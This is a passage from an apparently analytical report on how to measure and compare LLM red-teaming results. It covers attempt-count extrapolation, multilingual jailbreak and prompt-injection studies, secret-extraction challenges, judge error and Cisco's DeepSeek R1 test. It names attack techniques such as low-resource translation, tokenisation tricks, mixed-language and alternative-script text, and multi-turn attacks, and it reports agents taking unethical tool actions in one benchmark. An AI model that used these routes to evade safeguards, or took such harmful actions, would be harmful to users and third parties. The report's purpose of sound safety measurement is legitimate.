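where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the type of attack. One small Llama model was an exception. Every prompt broke it within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no stubborn cases to slow the average, which climbed faster than a power law allows.

These patterns can fit the same measurements and still predict different success rates at higher attempt counts. Extending a power law through Opus 4.5's rates at 10 and 100 attempts gives about 82% after 1,000. The crude model in the table stays at 63% however many attempts are made, because it assumes the remaining scenarios can't be broken. The three published rates aren't enough to tell which prediction is closer.

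*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to forecast success within many attempts from a few attempts per query. It assumes that success rates across queries follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, which it estimates from the counts for each query. A beta distribution that matches Opus 4.5's averages at 1 and 10 attempts predicts about 85% success at 100, well above the measured 63%. This is a harsh test, since counts for each query contain much more information than two averages. The gap is still a good reason to test with as many attempts as the claim covers, rather than extrapolate from ten to a thousand.

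### Attacks outside the tested set

All of these calculations assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Kaur states that if testers draw their probes from one distribution and real attackers draw from another, a zero result in the test places no limit on the failure rate under real attacks. A model could fail on a type of attack that makes up a tiny share of the test but nearly all of the attacks it meets in use. More probes from the same source would only tighten the bound on the failure rate for the test distribution.

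Trajectory Labs had developed its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so the zero result measures how well those attacks carried over to newer models. That is a fair test of whether known attacks still work, but a weaker test of what someone could do by working directly against auto mode. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The difference between a bound of 0.42% and one of 4.1% is small compared with the effect of a better attacker, such as Gray Swan's stronger version of Shade.

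Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that on 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic announced the zero, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack was outside the tested set and, by Rehberger's account, worked in three or four of every five runs.

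## Official multilingual tests in Singapore and between governments

Attackers can write in any language, so an English-only test misses many possible attacks. Anthropic's broadest test covers seven languages but pools their results. Two series of official tests provide more detail. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, held red-teaming challenges in 2024 and 2026 with teams from across Asia. A network of government AI safety institutes has also jointly tested models in up to ten languages.

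### The 2024 challenge on cultural bias

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) covers the first contest, which the agency ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. In November 2024, 54 people from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam met in Singapore. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. They looked for stereotypes in the answers of four models: Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23 8B and SEA-LION v3, a Southeast Asian model from AI Singapore.

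Each team in Singapore tested English and one language of its own country. The eight regional languages were Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Thai and Vietnamese, with Malaysia and Singapore both testing Malay. The online round added Tamil. One language is a small sample for a country like India, where the in-person team tested only Hindi.

Most of the red teamers were experts in language, culture or society rather than AI, and they wrote their own probes. IMDA told them to act as ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks. In its guide, IMDA rejects a request for a story about a woman who fails at work because women are less capable, but approves a user's question about whether to keep a colleague who may soon be pregnant. Red teamers could use up to three prompts per attempt and earned the most points for using only one, because IMDA wanted short probes that it could later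 turn into a benchmark. A single prompt was enough for 86.1% of the accepted results.

In two online workshops, the participants also helped define the harm, ranking kinds of bias by how much each mattered in their country. The organisers then chose gender, geography or nationality, race or religion, and social class, plus an open category for local concerns such as caste in India and physical appearance in South Korea.

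When red teamers thought an answer was biased, they flagged it and gave a reason. An annotator then accepted or rejected the flag. IMDA staff judged the English answers, and one annotator per country judged those in the regional language. The annotators had half a day of training, and the organisers made the final decision in disputes.

| Part of the 2024 challenge | Flagged answers | Accepted | Share accepted |
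|---|---|---|---|
| English, in person | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| Regional languages, in person | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| All languages, online | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

IMDA's "success rate" is the share of answers flagged as biased by red teamers that annotators accepted. It measures how often annotators agreed with red teamers, and is not an attack success rate in the usual sense. The rate would be the same whether red teamers got a biased answer on every second try or every fiftieth, and the report does not count the conversations in which the model answered well.

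The 18-point gap between English and the regional languages is too large to be chance, but different people judged the two sets, and the prompts also differed. One lenient annotator could raise a whole country's rate. IMDA acknowledges that acceptance rates varied significantly between countries and the red teamers' language skills affected the result. It still takes the gap as a sign that safeguards may be weaker outside English. That may well be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. IMDA also points out that regional languages made up 69.4% of the accepted results, which is even less informative because they made up 62.5% of the flags.

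IMDA states that models did significantly worse in every regional language except Mandarin and Hindi than they did in English, but it gives no rates by language and no results by model. One table's caption mentions a breakdown by country, but the table lists types of bias.

The report is much better at explaining why answers are hard to judge. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar, and a red teamer flagged the answer for leaving out other regions. IMDA thinks the answer may have been sensible, since many people there look for a partner from a similar culture. Other probes forced the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. The model may have picked whichever group was named first, so IMDA suggests swapping the order to check.

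### The 2026 challenge on leaked data

The second contest changed the harm, the targets and the rules for what counted. Teams from 14 countries met in January 2026 to extract protected information from seven simulated applications, including a vending machine assistant, a coding assistant and an invoice processor (IMDA, 2026). The five new countries were Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines.

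Each application contained a hidden string of text that was different for every red teamer. Red teamers scored by finding and submitting their string, so the test didn't need annotators. This method suits tests for data leaks, where the secret either gets out or doesn't, but it wouldn't work for stereotypes.

Each country still had one regional language, and the new members added Burmese, Filipino, Khmer and Lao, for a total of twelve. IMDA machine-translated the seven applications into each language and had the partner institutes check the translations. The red teamers again wrote the attacks, and this time many of them had backgrounds in AI or cybersecurity. They had three hours, half for English and half for their regional language. Everyone solved at least one challenge in each half, but only six people solved all seven in both.

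Because the applications were the same in both halves, this comparison of languages is fairer than the one from 2024.

| Type of attack | Success in English | Success in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting gaps in the system's grasp of a language | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Exploiting how the system splits text into small units | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Using politeness, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
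| Disguising the request as another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that applications in regional languages were more vulnerable to most types of attack. This is literally correct, since three of the four rates are higher, but one is higher by only a percentage point, and the only large rise is in the second row. Attacks that relied on politeness or custom worked better in English, although one might expect them to work best in a local language. IMDA is also rather generous about the English results, describing the applications as "able to effectively identify the underlying intent" of a type of attack that succeeded 48.15% of the time.

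The rates are hard to check because IMDA doesn't give the number of attempts or define an attempt. The regional figures are averages over countries, so a country with few attempts may count as much as one with many. IMDA also doesn't state whether the English or the regional half came first. If everyone did English first, they would have practised on the same seven puzzles before starting the regional versions. Even the number of red teamers is uncertain. IMDA puts it at over 80, but five from each of 14 institutes would be 70, and the acknowledgements list 68.

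One red teamer got a secret out of an application on the first attempt in Khmer, but needed 58 attempts with the same question in English. In another case, the same Khmer question revealed one secret string but not another. IMDA suggests that the system may have split the unfamiliar string into irregular pieces and failed to protect all of it. That could be right, but the report shows only one run with each string, so the difference could be due to chance. IMDA advises developers to run each prompt repeatedly.

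Both underlying models, SEA-LION v4 and Google's Gemma 3, belong to the Gemma family and have 27 billion parameters. The organisers had also deliberately built weaknesses into the applications, and the easiest had no meaningful safeguards. The rates therefore can't serve as estimates for commercial products, and the differences between English and the regional languages are more useful.

### The institutes' test in ten languages

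In both challenges, people made up their own attacks. The government institutes instead gave every model the same set of prompts in each language, as in a benchmark. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts three joint exercises published by the network. The first was a pilot on one model in late 2024. The second, in early 2025, was about language, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

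Institutes and government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. They ran the tests in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They wanted a mix of languages with plenty of training data and with little, but could only choose languages in which an institute had fluent staff.

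The prompts came from three existing datasets. A full set had 699: 251 prompt injections or jailbreaks, 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes used machine and human translation and had native speakers check the result. Vij and colleagues count over 6,000 newly translated prompts, which fits nine full sets (6,291). But the chapters on Cantonese and Farsi describe smaller sets of 148 and 248, which would make the total 5,300 at most. Either way, the test has no more than 699 different prompts, and the translations of each prompt are closely related.

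Translation sometimes changed the test. The Malay version of a request to "forge" someone's handwriting used a neutral word for copying. A Canadian annotator judged the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems has expired in Canada, so a prompt about reproducing one no longer involved anything illegal.

On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Acceptance rates in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of those in English. Protection against injections and jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, only about half of the answers in this area were acceptable for at least one model.

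The Japanese and Korean chapters have the best evidence that language matters, because they compare the same injections in two languages. In Japan's own test, injections succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. The Korean institute found 127 cases in which an injection worked in only one of the two languages, 98 of them in Korean and 29 in English. If language made no difference, a split this uneven would almost never arise by chance.

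On privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points. French differed from English by only about one point overall, but that average combines a clear weakness against injections with better results on private information.

The scores for languages the models handled poorly may be too high. Annotators often marked Telugu answers harmless because they were irrelevant to the question, and one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. The two models rarely replied fully in Cantonese. The Telugu chapter suggests that a model should reply that it doesn't understand the language, but this almost never happened.

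### When the automated judge disagrees with people

A third language model judged every answer, and people then checked its verdicts. The model and the human checkers disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French, 6.7% in Korean and 5% or less in each of the other four languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cites the Japanese and Telugu disagreement rates in its discussion of how safety training can degrade outside English.

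Unlike these percentages, the full counts in the Japanese chapter show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict. They cover 400 prompts on each model, excluding the injections. People found 111 unacceptable answers among the 800. The judge caught 52 of them and missed 59, and it never rejected an answer that a person had accepted. It therefore disagreed with people about acceptability in only 7.4% of cases, yet missed more than half of the failures. A developer relying on it would have reported a failure rate of 6.5% rather than 13.9%.

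The judge's most common mistake across languages was accepting answers that began with a warning but then helped. It also often failed to recognise refusals, particularly in Farsi, where models tended to explain first and decline later. Disagreements about refusals matter less for safety, and they seem to account for most of the French figure, since the French institute found that people and the judge agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

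The human verdicts are also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and only one person judged the Telugu answers. In Korea, four reviewers disagreed significantly in several cases, and some changed their minds on a second look. Annotators could see the automated verdict before giving their own, which probably made them agree with it more often, so the published disagreement rates may be too low.

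The third exercise fixed some of these problems. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of AI agents on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 79 tasks for each. The institutes added Hindi, dropped Cantonese and Malay, and used two automated judges instead of one. They also recorded whether each answer was comprehensible and in the right language. Annotators could still consult the automated verdicts, although Japan had recommended hiding them.

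The definition of success also changed. An agent now fails some tasks if it refuses a legitimate request or can't use its tools, so a lower pass rate in Telugu could mean that the agent is less safe or merely less competent. In the second exercise, incompetence could make a model look safer. The two exercises' scores therefore aren't comparable.

### What governments publish and what they leave out

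| | 2024 challenge | 2026 challenge | Joint test in ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for testers | full guide | summary of the rules | translation rules |
| Instructions for judges | full guide | none needed | criteria and sample sheets |
| Probes | examples | examples | datasets online |
| Results by language | English against the rest | English against an average of countries | a chapter on each except English |
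| Results by model | none | none | yes, but anonymous |
| Size of the test | flagged answers only | not given | 699 prompts in a full set |

Company reports seldom include the instructions for judges, which can matter as much as the rate. Under the institutes' rules, for example, a Cantonese answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure counted as acceptable because it also warned against doing so. The annotator followed the rule but questioned it in the report. The same answer would probably have failed Anthropic's test of influence operations, which counts partial help as a failure. Readers can notice such differences only when the publisher prints its rules.

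The language chapters are just as useful. A developer that wants to fix its model's Korean can learn from them what went wrong.

None of the three reports links a result to a named model. This may have made it easier for companies to cooperate with IMDA, which worked with the developers on both challenges. The case for anonymity is weaker in the joint test of open-weight models, because anyone can download both models and the prompts, rerun the test and find out which is which. However, Vij and colleagues note that they were mainly interested in the method, not in ranking models.

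In 2026 IMDA published successful attacks word for word, along with an annex on how to approach each application, but left out the number of attempts. Publishing the attacks probably did little harm because the targets were simulations, and including the number of attempts would have done no harm.

Taking part in these tests doesn't necessarily give a country the means to repeat them. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya annotated answers in the second exercise and wrote ten of the 158 agent tasks in the third, but there is no record of it running a model in either. Outsiders would also struggle to repeat the third exercise, because Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested.

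## How results change with the language of the probe

Testing only in English is not enough, because some models fail more often in other languages and some fail most often in English. You can't tell from a model's English failure rate whether its rates in other languages will be higher or lower. Most of the evidence comes from academic studies, which cover more languages than companies and governments do but usually test older or smaller models.

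### Yoruba, Nigerian Pidgin and Portuguese

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, sent six models 400 openly harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. They adapted 172 of the prompts from English datasets and wrote the other 228 around Nigerian politics, ethnic groups and local materials. Two native speakers per language judged a 30% sample of the answers, about 120 for each model in each language. The table gives the share of answers they found harmful and the share of Yoruba prompts that each model understood.

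| Model | English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Yoruba prompts understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 92% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 8% |

With 120 answers per cell, a gap of less than about ten points could easily be chance. GPT-4o Mini's rise from 18% to 23% in Pidgin falls within that range, but its rise to 41% in Yoruba is large enough to be convincing.

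Qwen3 looks almost perfectly safe in Yoruba mainly because it failed to understand most of the prompts. It refused only 1% of them. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes just repeated the prompt, and Aya 101 repeated a greeting. Anyanwu and colleagues sensibly recommend publishing a comprehension rate next to any harm rate, but their own measure is inconsistent. It shows GPT-4o Mini understanding only 50% of the English prompts, fewer than in Yoruba, apparently because the annotators counted most of its refusals as misunderstandings. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts but was rated as understanding 98%. The Yoruba comprehension rates are more reliable because every model except Gemini refused almost nothing in that language.

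Red-team results can also differ between English and another widely spoken European language. In *A Multilingual Red Teaming–Driven Safety Analysis of LLMs* (2026), Pandeiro, Cabarrão and Moniz compared GPT-4o with four models from the translation company Unbabel/TransPerfect, where two of the three researchers work. They used up to 170 requests per language. GPT-4o translated the English requests into Portuguese, a native speaker checked the translations, and a person judged the answers.

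All five models gave unsafe answers more often in Portuguese than in English. The company's Sugarloaf 4.0 did so in 16 of 165 cases (9.7%) in English and 34 of 165 (20.6%) in Portuguese, a difference unlikely to be chance. GPT-4o did so in 19 of 166 cases (11.4%) in English and 20 of 163 (12.3%) in Portuguese, a negligible difference. A second annotator reviewed about a tenth of the data and agreed with the first more often in English, so inconsistent judging may account for part of the smaller gaps.

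### Larger benchmarks find gaps in both directions

Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, expanded 200 harmful English prompts into variants in 60 languages and another 500 into variants in 44. A language model specialised in safety, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, judged the answers. These are the attack success rates by prompt for five of the models:

| Model | 200 English originals | Translated variants | 500 English originals | Translated variants |
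|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A developer who tested Olmo only on the 200 English prompts would have reported no successful attacks. Testing Llama only in English would have made it look too vulnerable, and Gemma's gap changes direction between the two sets of prompts. The columns differ in more than language, because the variants also have new wording and details. On the larger set, paraphrasing alone raised success rates by up to 3.7 points, which is too little to explain Olmo's or Apertus's gap.

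Closed models also differ in whether their failure rate is highest in English or in another language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five developers on 315 prompts in ten languages. Varying the randomness settings gave 61 configurations, and running every prompt ten times in each produced 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 judged. The failure rate was highest in English in 22 of the 61 configurations. Because settings of the same model behave much alike, it is fairer to count by model, and English had the highest failure rate in 6 of the 16.

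The Grok models failed on 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Misunderstanding affected only about 2% of Grok's answers, too few to explain this reversal of the expected pattern. OpenAI's models followed that pattern more often, with their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese. Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation for the reversal, which also appeared on a second dataset.

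Language can affect what an agent does as well as what it writes. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models workplace tools and 108 clearly unethical requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter. They wrote the requests in Portuguese, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. They tested each model on every request in all five languages, with six levels of social pressure and two system prompts, and OpenAI's o4-mini judged the resulting 194,400 trials.

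When the system prompt told models to refuse unethical requests, 14 of the 30 took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, 4 did so less often, and 12 had the same rate in both, mostly zero. Portuguese was similar, with 14 models worse than in English and 5 better, while Spanish and Mandarin showed no clear difference. Llama 3.1 8B had the most extreme gap, acting on 1.23% of the English requests and 40.22% of the Hindi ones. With a neutral system prompt, the overall rate of harmful actions rose from 2.76% to 13.64%, and only Hindi and Spanish were significantly worse than English.

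Comparisons between languages are unreliable when the models also differ. *Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports attack success rates in Gujarati and Kannada that are four to five times the English rate, but rates under 5% in French, German and Spanish. The French, German and Spanish figures come from another team's tests of larger models, so only the English rate can be compared directly with the Gujarati and Kannada rates.

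AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the most probes per language. It has over 24,000 prompts in each language, half public for practice and half private for the official test, and public results in English and French. A tuned group of safety models judges the answers. If the 12,000 private prompts cover the twelve hazard categories evenly, each category has about 1,000, which is enough to measure a language properly. But MLCommons grades systems against a reference system, and "Good" covers anything from half to one and a half times the reference's number of violations. A chatbot could therefore earn "Good" in both languages with up to three times as many violations in French as in English, relative to the reference.

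### Whether the 2023 findings still hold

Much of the concern about language goes back to two results from 2023, which Bonás and colleagues summarise. Yong, Menghini and Bach raised GPT-4's jailbreak rate from under 1% to 79% by translating prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text for models to train on. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of English prompts and 28.25% of Bengali prompts.

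Translation alone now works much less well as a jailbreak. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models with 47 prompts in English, Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu and judged the answers by hand. Only DeepSeek's jailbreak rate exceeded 10% in any language, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. They compare this with 83.49% for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili in 2023. That figure probably comes from a test that added an adversarial instruction to the translation, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement.

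Stronger models did even better in the workplace test. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful action in any of the five languages, in 6,480 trials each. Gemini also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a matched set, so it could use the tools. But all five languages are widely spoken, and the requests were plain rather than adversarial.

Marx and Dunaiski also replayed 55 multi-turn attacks, which succeeded against the seven models 52.7% to 83.6% of the time in English and 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. For these older models, the number of turns affected success more than the language did.

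The 2023 rates are therefore out of date for leading models, but safety training still carries over unevenly across languages in many smaller and open-weight models. None of these studies tested GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

### Translating probes or having speakers write them

Translation lets a tester make the same request in every language, which makes the rates easier to compare, but it also introduces errors. Native speakers rated 945 prompts translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali for Zhang and colleagues. They found that 106 (11%) had problems, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible and 66 with noticeable problems. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Such mistakes badly distorted a few prompts, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular prompts were in particular languages.

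Marx and Dunaiski consider translation quality the critical factor. When native speakers corrected the machine translations and continued the conversations themselves, the average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. However, the speakers also adapted to the model's answers. The success rate in English, where there was no translation to correct, rose by 15.3 points, more than in Kiswahili, isiXhosa or isiZulu. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the speakers adapting their attacks.

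Translated English probes leave out harms specific to a culture, which is the better argument for writing probes natively in each language. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes commissioning an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, to write Hindi prompts on hate and sex-related crimes, because suppliers who relied on machine translation and a lay understanding had known limitations. MLCommons' *Expanding AILuminate* describes a pilot of over 7,000 text-and-image prompts for languages including Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Native speakers validate the prompts, and the hazard categories vary by region.

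In the Nigerian results, requests for harmful instructions succeeded 27% of the time in both English and Pidgin, but requests for cultural stereotypes succeeded 26% of the time in English and 44% in Pidgin. A test made up only of requests for harmful instructions would not have shown this difference.

Natively written probes are harder to compare across languages, because a higher success rate may just mean that one country's writers were better at writing attacks. As a compromise, Neuwinger and colleagues translated a template and filled its blanks with either generic details or local groups, institutions and events. The local versions usually worked less often, but when the wording stayed the same, the two versions had fewer than half of their successful attacks in common. Local details are therefore worth adding for coverage, even though they don't make the attacks stronger.

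Real users also mix languages in one message. Anyanwu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yoo and colleagues in which mixed-language attacks raised success rates by nearly 47% over English-only prompts across ten models. Many Nigerians mix languages in everyday speech, so a tester who sends only pure Yoruba and pure English misses a common kind of input. The Frontier Model Forum also lists text in an alternative script, such as a language written in Roman letters, as a way to get past filters. A report should give a separate success rate for mixed text, since neither language's result predicts it.

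### How a weak judge creates or hides a gap

Most of these studies use a language model as judge, and the judge may be weak in the same languages as the model it is judging. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares two automated judges with human annotators on 50 prompts per language. Qwen Guard was right every time in Korean but only 70% of the time in Swahili, and Gemma Guard was right 88% of the time in Korean and 64% in Swahili. A model that scores well on other tasks in a language can still be a poor judge of safety in it. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model with the best Korean score on a knowledge test was the worst at judging safety in Korean.

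Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, isolated the effect of language on the judge. They translated the same English answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi and had six models judge every version. On violence and crime, GPT-4o Mini's safety verdicts agreed across languages only 85% of the time, compared with 94% to 97% for the other five judges. Because every version came from the same answers, the disagreements must have come from the judges or the translation.

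The effect on a published rate depends on which mistakes the judge makes. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of failures the judge catches and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Swahili. The English judge is accurate, and the table gives two possibilities for Swahili.

| | True failures | Caught | Safe answers flagged | Reported rate |
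|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 95 | 9 | 10.4% |
| Swahili, equally safe, strict judge | 100 | 95 | 135 | 23.0% |
| Swahili, half as safe, lenient judge | 200 | 100 | 8 | 10.8% |

The strict judge produces a gap that doesn't exist, and the lenient one obscures a doubling of the failure rate. Yet the strict judge grades 86% of the answers correctly and the lenient one 89%, which would look respectable in a report. The lenient case is realistic, since the automated judge in the joint government test missed slightly more than half of the failures in Japanese.

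Average accuracy across languages is even less informative. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), GPT-4o's verdicts matched people's over 86% of the time on average across ten languages. In six lower-resource languages, however, they apparently matched those of a second automated judge, Llama Guard 3, only 71.67% of the time. *IndicSafe* (2026) covers 12 South Asian languages and had bilingual people check 5% of the verdicts. The resulting agreement score of about 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, pools all the languages and could hide very low agreement in one of them.

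If people check enough answers in each language to estimate s and f, the tester can correct the rate:

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For the strict judge, this gives (0.23 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or 10%, which is the true rate. It is hard to get enough failures to estimate s, because a random check of 50 answers would contain only about five if the failure rate is 10%. It is therefore better to check extra answers that seem likely to be harmful, then adjust for how they were selected.

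*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), on how safety training affects the quality of answers in different languages, describes two checks that take less work. One rejudged a sample with a second model, and the other translated 2,700 answers back into English. Neither changed the rates by more than about 2.5 points. Bonás and colleagues also counted tool calls mechanically, without a judge, and the same languages still did worse than English. That count includes harmless calls, but it makes it unlikely that the judge caused the gap.

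The rule for unintelligible answers matters as much as the judge's skill. In *Minionese* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, any answer that the judge doesn't classify as a refusal counts as a successful attack. By that rule, Qwen3, which refused only 1% of the Yoruba prompts, could have an attack success rate as high as 99% in that language. The Nigerian annotators, who looked for harmful content, put the success rate at 1%.

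### Dividing a fixed number of probes among languages

With a fixed budget, each added language leaves fewer probes for the others. The table applies the upper-bound formula for a zero result to a budget of 1,000 independent probes divided among languages.

| Languages | Probes in each | Upper bound on the failure rate in one language after no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 333 | 0.9% |
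| 10 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 60 | about 17 | 16% |

A company that splits 1,000 probes evenly across ten languages can accurately report no failures in 1,000 probes, but only 100 of them tested Korean. The pooled upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate applies to the average over the ten languages, not to Korean alone.

Even the 3% bound applies only to one language chosen in advance. If all ten languages had a true failure rate of 3%, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them showed no failures by luck. To be 95% confident about all ten at once, the company would have to raise the bound to about 5%.

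Comparing two languages takes more probes than testing one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model fails on 10% of probes in Hindi and 5% in English, a tester needs about 340 independent probes in each language. Using the same probes in both languages can reduce that number if each probe tends to produce the same result in both.

Testing in a few widely spoken languages covers many people and lets testers find fluent attackers and check the judge properly. A precise rate in Spanish is more useful than ten rates that are mostly noise. But Spanish results are weak evidence about a product whose users write in Yoruba, and safeguards may be weakest in the language with the fewest users. Attackers can use any language and will choose one that works.

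The Frontier Model Forum suggests testing languages in tiers, with full testing in high-priority languages, basic testing in more, and a minimum for the rest. It recommends covering more languages when testing for jailbreaks than when testing ordinary use, and publishing results by language instead of as one combined score. A few probes per language are enough to find large weaknesses. If a model fails on 20% of probes in some language, 17 independent probes have about a 98% chance of producing at least one failure, and the tester can then run more probes in that language.

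For most products, red-team testing should prioritize the languages users speak. A company with customers in Nigeria could divide 900 of its 1,000 probes equally among English, Pidgin and Yoruba. If the 300 probes in one of these languages produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate in that language would be 1%. The other 100 probes could be spread across six more languages, which would be enough to detect a failure rate of 20% in any of them.

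## Headline rates from outside testers and why they seldom compare

On 31 January 2025, the networking company Cisco reported that DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese reasoning model, had failed all of its jailbreak tests. The general press, including Fortune (2025), soon repeated the 100% attack success rate. The rate is accurate, but it comes from 50 prompts and one unpublished attack. Outside testers using other methods have reported very different rates for the same models.

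### Cisco's test of DeepSeek R1

Cisco's researchers, working with the University of Pennsylvania, picked 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an automated program searched for a wording that would get the model to comply. The 100% is therefore a rate per request, meaning that the program found a jailbreak for all 50. Cisco doesn't state how many wordings the program could try. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

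With 50 successes in 50, the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is the rate p at which a clean sweep would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p^50 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.93

The interval runs from 93% to 100%. That is narrow enough to support Cisco's main finding, since a model that fails on 93% of requests is hardly better protected than one that fails on all of them. However, the interval applies only to HarmBench requests under Cisco's program.

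Fifty prompts are too few to separate models with similar failure rates. Cisco tested five other models the same way, and ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* lists their rates. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed on 96% of the requests, GPT-4o on 86%, Gemini 1.5 Pro on 64% and OpenAI's o1-preview on 26%. DeepSeek failed on all 50 prompts and Llama on 48. If the two models were equally weak, the same model would have resisted both of the remaining prompts about half the time.

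ITPro also gives 26% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a misprint for 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* puts every model other than DeepSeek and o1 between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also supports 36%. It reports that Claude failed on 87.5% of cybercrime prompts and about 26% of the rest, which fits 7 of 8 and 11 of 42, or 18 of 50 overall. The cybercrime rate is imprecise, since a result of 7 in 8 has a confidence interval from 47% to nearly 100%.

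Cisco wrote that R1 "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which is fair for o1-preview but hardly for Llama. Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. Nothing in the test supports this, as ITPro points out, and Llama, a conventional and expensive model, failed almost as often.

Cisco has a commercial interest in its findings. The testers came from Robust Intelligence, a security firm that Cisco had bought the year before. Their method resembles the one in Cisco's product AI Defense, and the report recommends that companies use third-party guardrails. But the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI has since found much the same weakness in a later DeepSeek model. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes three FAR.AI attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every subject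 area. The model refused every harmful request that the testers made directly, so its attack success rate is either zero or close to 100%, depending on whether a plain request counts as an attack. Struppek and colleagues don't give the number of prompts, though an average of 99.6% for two of the attacks suggests at least a couple of hundred.

### The same models in other tests

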